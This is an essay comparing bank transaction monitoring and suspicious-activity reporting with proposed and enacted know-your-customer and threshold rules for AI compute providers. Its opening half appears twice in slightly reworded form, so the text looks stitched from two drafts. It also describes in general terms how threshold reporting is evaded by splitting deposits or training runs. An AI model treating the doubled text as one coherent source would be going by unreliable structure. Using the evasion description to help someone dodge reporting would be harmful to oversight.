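# What bank transaction monitoring predicts for the monitoring of AI computing

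## How banks watch transactions and report suspicion

Transaction monitoring is the automated screening of bank customers' payments for patterns that may indicate crime. In most countries, banks are legally required to do it and to send the authorities a confidential report when they suspect a customer is breaking the law. Researchers and some governments now want a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips, which would watch for forbidden or dangerous uses of large amounts of computing and report them. Nobody has run such a system for long, but banks have monitored payments for decades, and auditors and academics have measured many of the results. The banking record is therefore a reasonable source of predictions, at least where the two kinds of monitoring are similar, and judging where they are requires some knowledge of how banks monitor and report.

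### Why banks look for laundered money

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look legal. It is usually described in three steps, as in *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system. In placement, the launderer gets the money into the financial system, for example by paying cash into an account. In layering, he moves it around, often through many accounts, to confuse anyone tracing it. In integration, he brings it back through further transactions until it looks legal. These steps tend to leave traces in bank records, so banks are a natural place to look for laundering.

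Congress first required banks to report cash transactions. Under the 1970 law now known as the Bank Secrecy Act, they had to report those over $10,000, identify the people making them, and keep records that investigators could follow later. Bank customers, a major bank, a trade association and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law in court and lost in 1974, according to a speech on the system's history by FinCEN's then director, *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr. Director, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (Freis, 2012). Two years later the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment privacy right in the records a bank keeps about them. Congress passed a financial privacy law in response, but the reporting duty survived.

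A 1986 law made money laundering itself a federal crime. It also banned structuring, which means splitting a transaction so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

At the time, banks had a clumsier process for reporting suspicions than for reporting large sums of cash. A bank that distrusted a customer filled in several copies of a "criminal referral form" for its regulators and the police, or ticked a box marked "suspicious" on the cash report. Investigators struggled to match up the copies. According to FinCEN's timeline, law enforcement wanted more information on suspicious transactions, so a 1992 law created the suspicious activity report (SAR). From April 1996, banks sent each SAR once, to a single database. According to Freis, the Treasury wanted to move from the "mechanical reporting" of millions of cash transactions to "judicious reporting of relatively fewer, but more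 significant, suspicious transactions".

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, greatly expanded the system. It added terrorist financing to the list of things to look for, tightened identity checks, and required financial institutions of all kinds to run anti-money-laundering programs. The SAR duty then spread to money transmitters and similar businesses in January 2002, casinos that October, securities brokers in 2003, insurers in 2005, and mortgage lenders in 2012. A 2025 law added issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency), and FinCEN (2026) has scheduled investment advisers to follow in January 2028, after a delay.

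The law also came to require banks to have internal controls, an officer responsible for compliance, staff training and independent testing, all of which supervisors examine. When Congress amended the system in January 2021, it complained that the framework assumed decades-old technology and had never been comprehensively reformed. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rewriting the program rules to focus more on results.

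Other countries run broadly similar systems because they follow common standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Those standards require financial institutions to keep records, verify identities and act against illicit flows of money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes these requirements and proposes a comparable role for computing companies. The national agency that receives the reports is generally called a financial intelligence unit (FIU), and the American one is FinCEN. Some countries call SARs suspicious transaction reports, and their thresholds and deadlines differ from the American ones used below.

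### One customer, from account opening to court

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by auditors who work for the US Congress, follows the bank supervisors' manual and divides monitoring into five parts: spotting unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to report, writing and filing the report, and watching the customer afterwards.

Suppose Ruth Keller opens an account for Harbor Lane Furniture LLC, a shop she runs in Ohio. The bank must first establish who its customer is, a duty called know-your-customer (KYC). Because the customer is a company, the bank must identify every person who owns 25 percent or more of it, plus one person who controls it. Keller owns 60 percent, her brother 30 and a friend 10. So the bank collects and verifies the names, birth dates, addresses and identification numbers of Keller and her brother, but not the friend's.

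This check is limited because the bank may take the customer's word about who owns the company unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. The bank verifies that an owner is who she claims to be, but National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that this differs from establishing that she owns the company. Since February 2026, a bank also no longer has to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed to write that relief into the rule and to let banks collect ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies it. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) gives January 19, 2027 as the closing date for comments.

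Next the bank asks what the account is for. Keller expects about $40,000 a month in card sales and $5,000 in cash, and she pays two suppliers in North Carolina. The bank uses answers like these to build a risk profile, which it can compare with her later payments. It probably puts a furniture shop in a low-risk group. Certain foreign banks and senior foreign politicians get additional checks.

For eight months nothing happens. Then, in one week, Keller pays in $9,400 in cash on Monday, $8,900 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday, at three different branches. The week after, the company wires $26,000 to a firm abroad that she never mentioned. The bank's software has a rule that looks for several cash deposits just under $10,000 within a few days. Her deposits match it, so the software produces an alert, which is a case for a human to review. Nobody outside the bank knows about it yet, and the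 alert might easily be false because of how banks set such rules.

An analyst compares the deposits with the profile. The deposits may have an innocent explanation, such as a clearance sale or a customer who paid for a sofa in cash. If an explanation like that fits, the analyst records it and closes the alert. Here, such explanations don't account for the foreign wire, so the analyst passes the case to one of the bank's own investigators.

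The investigator goes through the account's whole history, looks for links with other customers, searches public records for the foreign firm, and perhaps has the branch ask Keller for an invoice. The bank can't search the shop. It can swap information with other banks under a voluntary scheme, but it can't compel them to share it. An investigation like this can usually produce, at most, stronger grounds for suspicion.

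That turns out to be enough, since the legal test asks for no more. A bank must file a SAR when a transaction, or several taken together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of these things:

- the money comes from illegal activity
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts

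Keller's deposits total $28,000, and the evasion ground fits them well. That ground doesn't depend on where the money came from, so the bank doesn't need a theory about drugs or fraud. The $5,000 figure is also a simplification. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* gave a range from no minimum for crimes by a bank's own insiders to $25,000 for some violations where the bank can't name a suspect. A bank may still report activity below the minimum, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (2011) explicitly allows voluntary reports of suspicions that the rule doesn't cover.

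Under the rule of the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, a bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect yet, it can take another 30 days to find one, but it must file within 60 days even if it finds none. If the violation is ongoing and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police and the FDIC's regional office at once.

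According to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Suspicious Activity Reports Surge* (2023), a SAR contains identifying details of everyone involved, the dates of the activity, codes for its type, the name of the institution, a contact there, and a written narrative. The investigator uses the narrative to explain why the activity seemed suspicious, such as why three ordinary-looking deposits seemed wrong.

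Keller doesn't find out, because a bank isn't allowed to tell the subject of a SAR that it has filed one. Disclosing the contents to outsiders such as journalists is a federal crime. According to Thomson Reuters Institute, those who file have immunity for the statements in the report and are shielded from having to produce it in legal proceedings. The reason for secrecy is fairly clear, since a launderer who hears about a report will move the money. But secrecy also means that if the bank has misread a clearance sale, Keller gets no chance to correct the mistake.

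Filing a SAR doesn't by itself freeze the account. The bank keeps watching, and reports again if the pattern continues.

FinCEN stores the report in a database that federal, state and some local agencies can search. If a federal agent investigating the firm abroad searches for its name some months later, Keller's SAR comes up and the agent has a new person to investigate. FinCEN also sends banks a list of people under investigation about every two weeks, and the banks have 14 days to report any matches in their records.

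A SAR is a lead, and the agent still needs evidence. The report can give investigators and prosecutors grounds to subpoena bank records, which can then support a conviction. GAO asked them about this use. In Keller's case, a prosecutor could charge structuring, or laundering if the agent can tie the cash to a crime. The agent might instead find that the foreign firm sells teak tables and close the file.

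### Reports triggered by a number and reports triggered by a judgment

Keller could have triggered a different report without looking suspicious. If she had deposited $6,000 in cash in the morning and $5,500 in the afternoon, the bank would have added the deposits together, because it must treat cash transactions on the same business day as one if it knows they come from the same person. The total of $11,500 exceeds the $10,000 threshold, so the bank would have filed a currency transaction report (CTR). Banks file CTRs whether or not they suspect a crime, so the reports cover jewellers and churches as well as drug dealers.

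The law exempts other banks, government bodies and listed companies. A bank can also exempt some smaller businesses that regularly handle cash, if it files for the exemption and reviews it every year. Each exemption depends on facts about the customer that are fairly easy to check, so the scheme remains close to one that a clerk or a computer could apply.

The reporting threshold is also easy to adjust. Since early 2025, FinCEN has used temporary orders to require money services businesses, such as check cashers and currency exchanges, in parts of the southwest border region to file CTRs for much smaller sums. The version that took effect in September 2026 covers cash transactions from $1,000 up to the ordinary threshold in particular ZIP codes of Texas and New Mexico (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). FinCEN could do this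 by changing a number, without explaining what a suspicious transaction looks like. The Treasury is now considering raising the general thresholds and giving banks some credit for how long they have known a customer.

A SAR depends on somebody's opinion. Two competent investigators can disagree about Keller's deposits, and both may have acted properly. An examiner can check whether a bank missed a CTR by adding up the cash in the ledger. To decide whether the bank missed a SAR, the examiner has to judge what it should have suspected, often after the customer is known to be a criminal.

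The two reports also differ in how easily people can evade them. Anyone can find out the CTR threshold and stay under it, whereas a launderer can only guess what an investigator will find odd. In practice, banks use SARs to report people who evade CTRs. This is roughly what happened to Keller, whose efforts to stay under the threshold created the pattern that drew attention. FinCEN takes the same approach at the border, where it encourages businesses to file voluntary SARs on customers who seem to be avoiding the $1,000 threshold.

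Compute monitoring could use either kind of report. Some existing rules require a report of every training run above a set amount of computing, which resembles the currency transaction report (CTR). Rules could also require reports of customers who seem to be doing something dangerous, as the suspicious activity report (SAR) does for banks. I'm wary of any argument that applies evidence about one kind to the other without acknowledging the difference.

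## How banks watch transactions and report suspicion

Transaction monitoring is the automated screening of bank customers' payments for patterns that may indicate crime. In most countries, banks are legally required to do it and to send the authorities a confidential report when they suspect a customer is breaking the law. Researchers and some governments now want companies that rent out AI chips to have a similar duty to watch for and report forbidden or dangerous uses of large amounts of computing. Nobody has run such a system for long, but banks have monitored payments for decades, and auditors and academics have measured many of the results. The banking record is therefore a reasonable basis for predictions, at least where the two kinds of monitoring are similar, and judging where they are requires some knowledge of how bank monitoring works.

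### Why banks look for laundered money

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look legal. It is usually described in three steps, as in *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system. In placement, the launderer puts the money into the financial system, for example by depositing cash. In layering, he moves it around, often through many accounts, to confuse anyone trying to follow it. In integration, he brings it back through further transactions until it looks legal. These steps tend to leave traces in bank records, so banks are a natural place to look for laundering.

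The 1970 law now called the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them, and keep records that investigators could follow later. Bank customers, a major bank, a trade association and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law in court and lost in 1974. *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr. Director, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (Freis, 2012) recounts the Supreme Court's ruling two years later that customers have no Fourth Amendment privacy right in the records a bank keeps about them. Congress passed a financial privacy law largely in response to that ruling, but banks still had to report cash transactions.

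A 1986 law made laundering itself a federal crime. It also banned structuring, which means splitting a transaction into parts so that each stays below a reporting threshold.

At the time, reporting a suspicion was clumsier than reporting a large sum of cash. A bank that distrusted a customer filled in several copies of a "criminal referral form" for its regulators and law enforcement, or ticked a box marked "suspicious" on the cash report. Investigators struggled to match up the copies. A 1992 law introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR) because, according to FinCEN's timeline, law enforcement needed more information on suspicious transactions. From April 1996, banks sent each SAR once, to a single database. Freis says the Treasury wanted to move from the "mechanical reporting" of millions of cash transactions to "judicious reporting of relatively fewer, but more significant, suspicious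 transactions".

Congress responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by passing the USA PATRIOT Act that October. The act made financing terrorism a crime, tightened identity checks, and extended the duty to run an anti-money-laundering program to financial institutions of all kinds. The duty to file SARs then spread to money transmitters and similar businesses in January 2002, casinos that October, securities brokers in 2003, insurers in 2005, and mortgage lenders in 2012. A 2025 law brought issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) into the system, and investment advisers are due to follow in January 2028, after a delay (FinCEN, 2026).

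The law also came to prescribe how a bank organizes this work. A bank must have internal controls, a responsible compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, all of which supervisors examine. When Congress amended the system in January 2021, it complained that the framework was designed for decades-old technology and had never been comprehensively reformed. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed rewriting the rules for these compliance programs to focus more on results.

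Other countries run broadly similar systems because they follow common standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Those standards require financial institutions to keep records, verify identities and act against illicit flows of money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes these requirements and proposes a comparable role for computing companies. Each country's reports go to its financial intelligence unit (FIU), which in the United States is FinCEN. Some countries call the reports suspicious transaction reports instead of SARs, and thresholds and deadlines vary.

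### One customer, from account opening to court

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, follows the bank supervisors' manual and divides monitoring into five parts: spotting unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to report, writing and filing the report, and watching the customer afterwards.

Suppose Ruth Keller opens a bank account for Harbor Lane Furniture LLC, a shop she runs in Ohio. The bank must first establish who its customer is, a duty called know-your-customer (KYC). Because the customer is a company, the bank must identify every person who owns 25 percent or more of it, plus one person who controls it. Keller owns 60 percent, her brother 30 and a friend 10. So the bank collects Keller's and her brother's names, birth dates, addresses and identification numbers and verifies their identities, but it doesn't need to identify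 the friend.

National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that this check verifies an owner's identity but does not establish that she owns the company. The bank may take the customer's word on ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. Since February 2026, banks have also been able to skip repeating the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed writing that relief into the rule itself and letting banks collect ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies it. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

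Next the bank asks what the account is for. Keller expects about $40,000 a month in card sales and $5,000 in cash, and she pays two suppliers in North Carolina. The bank uses answers like these to build a risk profile, which it can compare with her later payments. It probably puts a furniture shop in a low-risk group. It does additional checks on certain foreign banks and senior foreign politicians.

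For eight months nothing happens. Then, in one week, Keller deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $8,900 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday, at three different branches. The week after, the company wires $26,000 to a firm abroad that she never mentioned. The bank's software has a rule that flags several cash deposits just under $10,000 within a few days, so it produces an alert, which is a case for a human to review. Nobody outside the bank knows about the alert yet, and it may well be false.

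An analyst reviews the alert and compares the deposits with the profile. The deposits may have an ordinary explanation, such as a clearance sale or customers paying cash for sofas. If an explanation like that fits, the analyst records it and closes the alert. Here, such explanations don't account for the foreign wire, so the analyst passes the case to an investigator, who also works for the bank.

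The investigator reviews the account's whole history, looks for links with other customers, searches public records for the foreign firm, and may have the branch ask Keller for an invoice. The bank can't search the shop. It can swap information with other banks under a voluntary scheme, but it can't compel them to share it. Such an investigation can usually produce no more than a better-founded suspicion.

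That turns out to be enough, since the legal test asks for no more. A bank must file a SAR when a transaction, or a series of them, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of these things:

- the money comes from illegal activity
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts

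Keller's deposits total $28,000 and fit the evasion ground well. That ground doesn't depend on where the money came from, so the bank needs no theory about drugs or fraud. The $5,000 figure is also a simplification. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (September 2026) lists no minimum for abuse by a bank's own insiders, and otherwise a minimum of $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the violation and on whether the bank can identify a suspect. A bank may still report amounts below the minimum, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (2011) allows voluntary reports of suspicions that the duty doesn't cover.

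Under the rule of the FDIC, which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, a bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect yet, it can take another 30 days to find one, but it must file within 60 days of detection in every case. If a violation is ongoing and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement and the FDIC's regional office at once.

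According to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Suspicious Activity Reports Surge* (2023), the SAR form contains identifying details of everyone involved, the dates, codes for the type of activity, the name of the institution, a contact there, and a written narrative. In the narrative, the investigator explains why transactions that may look ordinary, such as three deposits, seemed suspicious.

Keller doesn't find out about the report, because the bank may never tell the subject of a SAR that it has filed one. Disclosing the contents to outsiders such as journalists is a federal crime. In return, according to Thomson Reuters Institute, those who file get immunity for statements in the report and a shield against legal discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents. The reason for secrecy is fairly clear, since a launderer who hears about a report will move the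 money. But secrecy also means that if the bank has misread a clearance sale, Keller gets no chance to correct it.

Filing a SAR doesn't by itself freeze the account. The bank keeps watching, and reports again if the pattern continues.

FinCEN stores the report in a database that federal, state and some local agencies can search. If a federal agent investigating the foreign firm searches for its name some months later, Keller's SAR comes up, and the agent has a new person to investigate. FinCEN also sends banks a list of people under investigation about every two weeks, and the banks have 14 days to report any matches in their records.

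A SAR is only a lead, so the agent still needs evidence. GAO surveyed federal investigators and prosecutors about using these reports as grounds to subpoena bank records that then support a conviction. In Keller's case, a prosecutor could charge structuring, or laundering if the agent can tie the cash to a crime. If the agent finds instead that the foreign firm sells teak tables, the agent closes the file.

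### Reports triggered by a number and reports triggered by a judgment

Keller could have triggered a different report without looking suspicious. If she had deposited $6,000 in cash in the morning and $5,500 in the afternoon, the bank would have added the deposits together, because the rule treats cash transactions on the same business day as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person. The total of $11,500 exceeds $10,000, so the bank would have filed a currency transaction report (CTR). A CTR does not imply that the bank suspects the customer, and the bank would file one for a jeweller or a church as well as for a drug dealer.

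The law exempts other banks, government bodies and listed companies. A bank can also exempt some smaller businesses that regularly handle cash, but it must file for the exemption and review it every year. Each exemption also depends on facts about the customer that are fairly easy to check, so the whole scheme remains close to one that a clerk or a computer could apply.

The reporting threshold is also easy to adjust. Since early 2025 FinCEN has used temporary orders to require CTRs for much smaller sums from money services businesses, such as check cashers and currency exchanges, in parts of the southwest border region. The version that took effect in September 2026 covers cash transactions from $1,000 up to the ordinary threshold in particular ZIP codes of Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*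 (2026). FinCEN could do this by changing a number, without explaining to anyone what a suspicious transaction looks like. The Treasury is considering raising the general thresholds and taking some account of how long a bank has known a customer.

A SAR depends on someone's judgment. Two competent investigators can disagree about Keller's deposits, and both may have acted properly. An examiner can check whether a bank missed a CTR by adding up the cash in the ledger. To identify a missing SAR, the examiner has to decide what the bank should have suspected, perhaps after the customer's crimes have come to light.

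CTRs are also easier to evade than SARs, because anyone can look up the CTR threshold and stay under it, while a launderer can only guess what an investigator will find odd. In practice, SARs help catch people who stay under the threshold. This is more or less what happened to Keller, whose efforts to avoid the threshold created the pattern that drew attention. FinCEN uses SARs the same way at the border, where it encourages businesses to file them voluntarily on customers who seem to be avoiding the $1,000 threshold.

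Compute monitoring could use either kind of report. A rule that requires a report once computing reaches a set amount, as several existing rules do, resembles the CTR, and a rule that requires reports on customers who seem to be doing something dangerous resembles the SAR. Evidence about how banks handle SARs may not apply at all to a CTR-type rule.

### What a compute provider can see

In computing, the counterpart of the bank is the compute provider, a company that rents out AI chips, such as a cloud company or data-center operator. An AI chip, or accelerator, performs enormous numbers of simple calculations, called operations, at the same time. These are mostly multiplications and additions. One computer may hold several chips, a cluster links many computers to work on one task, and a data center houses the clusters. A workload is any task a customer runs on this equipment.

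Regulators are most interested in the training run, in which an AI model learns from a large dataset. Training the most advanced models occupies tens of thousands of chips at once. Afterwards, the developer usually refines the model on smaller datasets and then puts it to use, which is called inference. The same chips can do all of these jobs, as well as graphics and scientific simulation, so knowing that someone rented them reveals very little about how they are being used.

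Providers already hold quite a lot of information, mostly for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues sorted it by how close it comes to the customer's actual work:

- Customer details, such as names, billing addresses and internet addresses. Customers can fake many of these.
- Billing data: which chips, how many, for how many hours. Customers can hardly falsify this, since the provider supplies the chips.
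- Measurements of the cluster, such as power use and traffic between computers. Providers collect these to keep the equipment healthy.
- Measurements of individual computers, such as how busy each chip and its memory are. Some providers collect these.
- The customer's code and data. Providers normally can't inspect these, by design.

A provider can use billing data alone to calculate a ceiling on how much computing a customer has used. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the time, and by the share of top speed that chips typically reach. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. No single workload the customer ran on those chips can have been larger. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it resembles a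 bank adding up a customer's cash transactions for the day. A customer could split a training run between several providers, which Heim and colleagues compare to structuring.

Finding out what kind of job is running, which is called workload classification, is harder. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to show up as a very large number of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and communicating little with the outside world. A provider can observe all of that without reading any code, but it would learn only that somebody is training a large model, not whether the model is meant to design drugs or write malware. Keller's bank has much the same problem, because it can see that $26,000 went to a firm abroad but not whether the firm sent any tables in return.

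The table pairs each stage in a bank with its closest equivalent in computing. Much of the right-hand column exists only as a proposal.

| Stage | In a bank | At a compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Thing to watch | Payment | Workload |
| Identity check | KYC on the customer and its main owners | KYC on customers who rent large clusters |
| Expected activity | Risk profile | Customer's declaration of what the chips are for |
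| Automated screening | Rules that turn payments into alerts | Compute accounting and workload classification that turn measurements into alerts |
| Human review | Staff with the account history | Staff with billing and hardware data, normally without code |
| Report triggered by a number | CTR | Report on a workload above a compute threshold |
| Report triggered by a judgment | SAR | Report on a suspicious workload |
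| Recipient | FIU | A receiving agency |
| Possible outcome | Investigation, trial, closed account | Investigation, penalty, loss of access to chips |

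## Rules and proposals that apply the banking model to computing

A rule for compute providers can copy four parts of the banking system: identity checks, reports of activity above a numerical threshold, reports of activity judged suspicious, and the power to refuse customers. Researchers have proposed versions of all four. US law so far relies mainly on identity checks, thresholds and refusals, most recently in a rule on foreign data centers that took effect on November 19, 2026. It makes little use of suspicion reports, which matters because much of the evidence on bank monitoring concerns them.

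### A know-your-customer scheme for rented chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) starts from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting them. Brad Smith of Microsoft had already called for something like KYC in AI, and Egan and Heim worked out what a scheme might contain.

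In Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider identifies customers whose total number of computing operations exceeds a threshold, which it can calculate from its billing data. For these customers, the provider gathers identifying information, checks for fraud and keeps records. It also reports any customer who matches a government-specified "high-risk" profile, and denies service to entities of concern if the government requires it. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run the scheme, partly so that officials would learn early about sudden advances in what AI models can do.

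The high-risk report falls between a CTR and a SAR. The government writes the profile and the provider looks for matches, so the provider exercises less judgment than Ruth Keller's bank did over her cash deposits. FinCEN's regular lists of people under investigation work in a similar way. How much judgment remains depends on the profile. A provider can check mechanically whether a customer is on an export blacklist, but if the profile describes a start-up with no visible source of funds, for example, the provider has to decide what counts as visible.

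Egan and Heim leave small workloads out for two reasons. More computing typically produces a more capable model, so they expect the most worrying models to come from the largest users, and a high threshold spares everyone else the paperwork. They also doubt that a Chinese company gains much from a few restricted chips, since China already has comparable capabilities. They worry more about exported chips than rented ones, because a buyer can pool chips from many small purchases and nobody can take them back, whereas a provider can cut off a tenant at any time. For the same reason, they opposed a blanket ban on renting to China, which they thought would make US cloud companies lose market share while China built up its own supply.

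The threshold would need regular updates. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a threshold that was right one year lets dangerous models through a few years later. Customers could also split their work between providers to stay below it. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate, and asked the government for guidance on doing so without breaking antitrust law.

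The scheme was deliberately limited to development, with inference left for later. This is a fairly large omission if the worry is misuse, because somebody who downloads a finished model and runs it to find software vulnerabilities may never come near a threshold designed for training.

Egan and Heim say they drew lessons from the "mature application of KYC in the financial sector". Banks have had these duties for decades, so "mature" is fair, but the case for copying the checks depends a good deal on whether they catch many criminals.

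### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

A year later, Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. They worried that regulators learn about AI development mostly from the developers, who have growing incentives to obscure their results. A provider has its own records of what the customer used, so a regulator can compare them with what the developer reports.

They propose four jobs for providers. The first is security, which includes protecting models from theft and has little to do with monitoring customers. The other three build on each other:

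- As a record keeper, the provider stores high-level information such as how much computing each customer used. Investigators can then trace a harmful model back to whoever trained it.
- As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the customer's statements are true. For example, it could confirm that a developer had reported a training run above the legal threshold, or that a model in use had the right license.
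- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Record keeping resembles a bank's duty to keep transaction records, and enforcement resembles closing an account. Verification goes further than the banking model, because under Heim and colleagues' scheme the provider would check what its customer told the government. Keller's bank compares her payments with what she told the bank, but has no routine way of checking what she told the tax office.

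A computing provider can't currently verify what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

The proposals also draw on precedents outside banking. Airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and some governments make telephone and internet companies retain data about their customers' activities. The airline comparison is useful because an airline decides whether to let a passenger board before the flight leaves, while a bank has usually let a payment through by the time it files a suspicious activity report.

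Many of the largest AI developers are compute providers themselves or work closely with one, which has no good parallel in banking. Heim and colleagues give the examples of OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. They want the rules to cover a company's use of its own chips, so that it can't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. That closes a legal loophole, but the company would still be reporting on itself, whereas a bank has at least some distance from the customers it reports on.

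The two papers also differ in tone about privacy. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme requires no privacy trade-off, because providers already have the usage figures. Heim and colleagues call balancing confidentiality against risk a critical challenge as the provider's role expands. Each position is reasonable for the scheme it addresses, because adding up chip-hours reveals little, and much less than verifying what a model is for would.

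### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The US government began with foreign customers of US compute providers. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. According to Heim and colleagues, it called for a know-your-customer (KYC) program for these customers and for reports when they trained highly capable models.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out in January 2024. US providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and the people behind the accounts, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The executive order had set an interim threshold for such models of 10^26 operations, almost three times the total in the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days. The rule would also have let the department prohibit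 or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

This was probably the government proposal that most closely matched the banking system. It combined KYC with a report triggered mainly by size and a power to shut out named customers, much like the Treasury's power over foreign banks. It left out American customers, but Heim and colleagues wanted to add them, arguing that domestic developers could just as well produce dangerous models.

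The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The identity check also rested on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the proposal kept part of its legal basis.

### The rule of November 2026

By then companies were making money from the gap that Egan and Heim had described. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, and data centers there rented computing to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains why this looked legal. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had banned exports of the chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but had not stated whether the ban covered renting. BIS had also advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing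 computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security first attached a know-your-customer condition to some chip sales. Its January rule on exports to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), called for customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) then covered foreign data centers in general. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

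Under this rule, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to restricted companies. Restricted companies, as the term is used here, are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

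#### What the threshold measures

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of how much a chip can do at full speed. BIS calculates it by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers involved, counting each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's score roughly the same for different number lengths, because chips typically work twice as fast on numbers half as long.

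Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips added together. National Law Review calculated that 758 H100s exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that BIS never enforced and has rescinded, would have allowed a customer more than twice as much per year without a license.

Unlike the thresholds in the earlier proposals, this one depends only on capacity, not on how long the customer uses it. If 758 H100s can each perform 10^15 operations per second and typically reach 40 percent of that speed, together they perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in Biden's order. The new limit therefore covers customers who are far from training the largest models. It also covers customers who use the chips for inference, which a threshold on training runs does not.

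Capacity is also easier to count. A threshold in total operations requires someone to decide which weeks of computing belong to the same training run. Banks avoid a similar problem with CTRs because the law specifies a single business day. A data center operator who applies the TPP limit needs only an inventory of chips and a list of who can use them, though the list is harder to compile than the inventory.

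A limit in TPP also becomes stricter as chips improve. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips reach the limit, and four of the newest racks exceed it. Inflation has similarly tightened the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, which covers far more ordinary purchases than it did in 1970. The authorities have to raise both limits over time if they want to keep covering the same sort of customer.

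#### A data center near Osaka

Minato Compute, a hypothetical operator, has 4,000 H100s near Osaka. It rents 600 to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen and another 300 to a locally owned Singapore start-up that is training a model for a client in Beijing.

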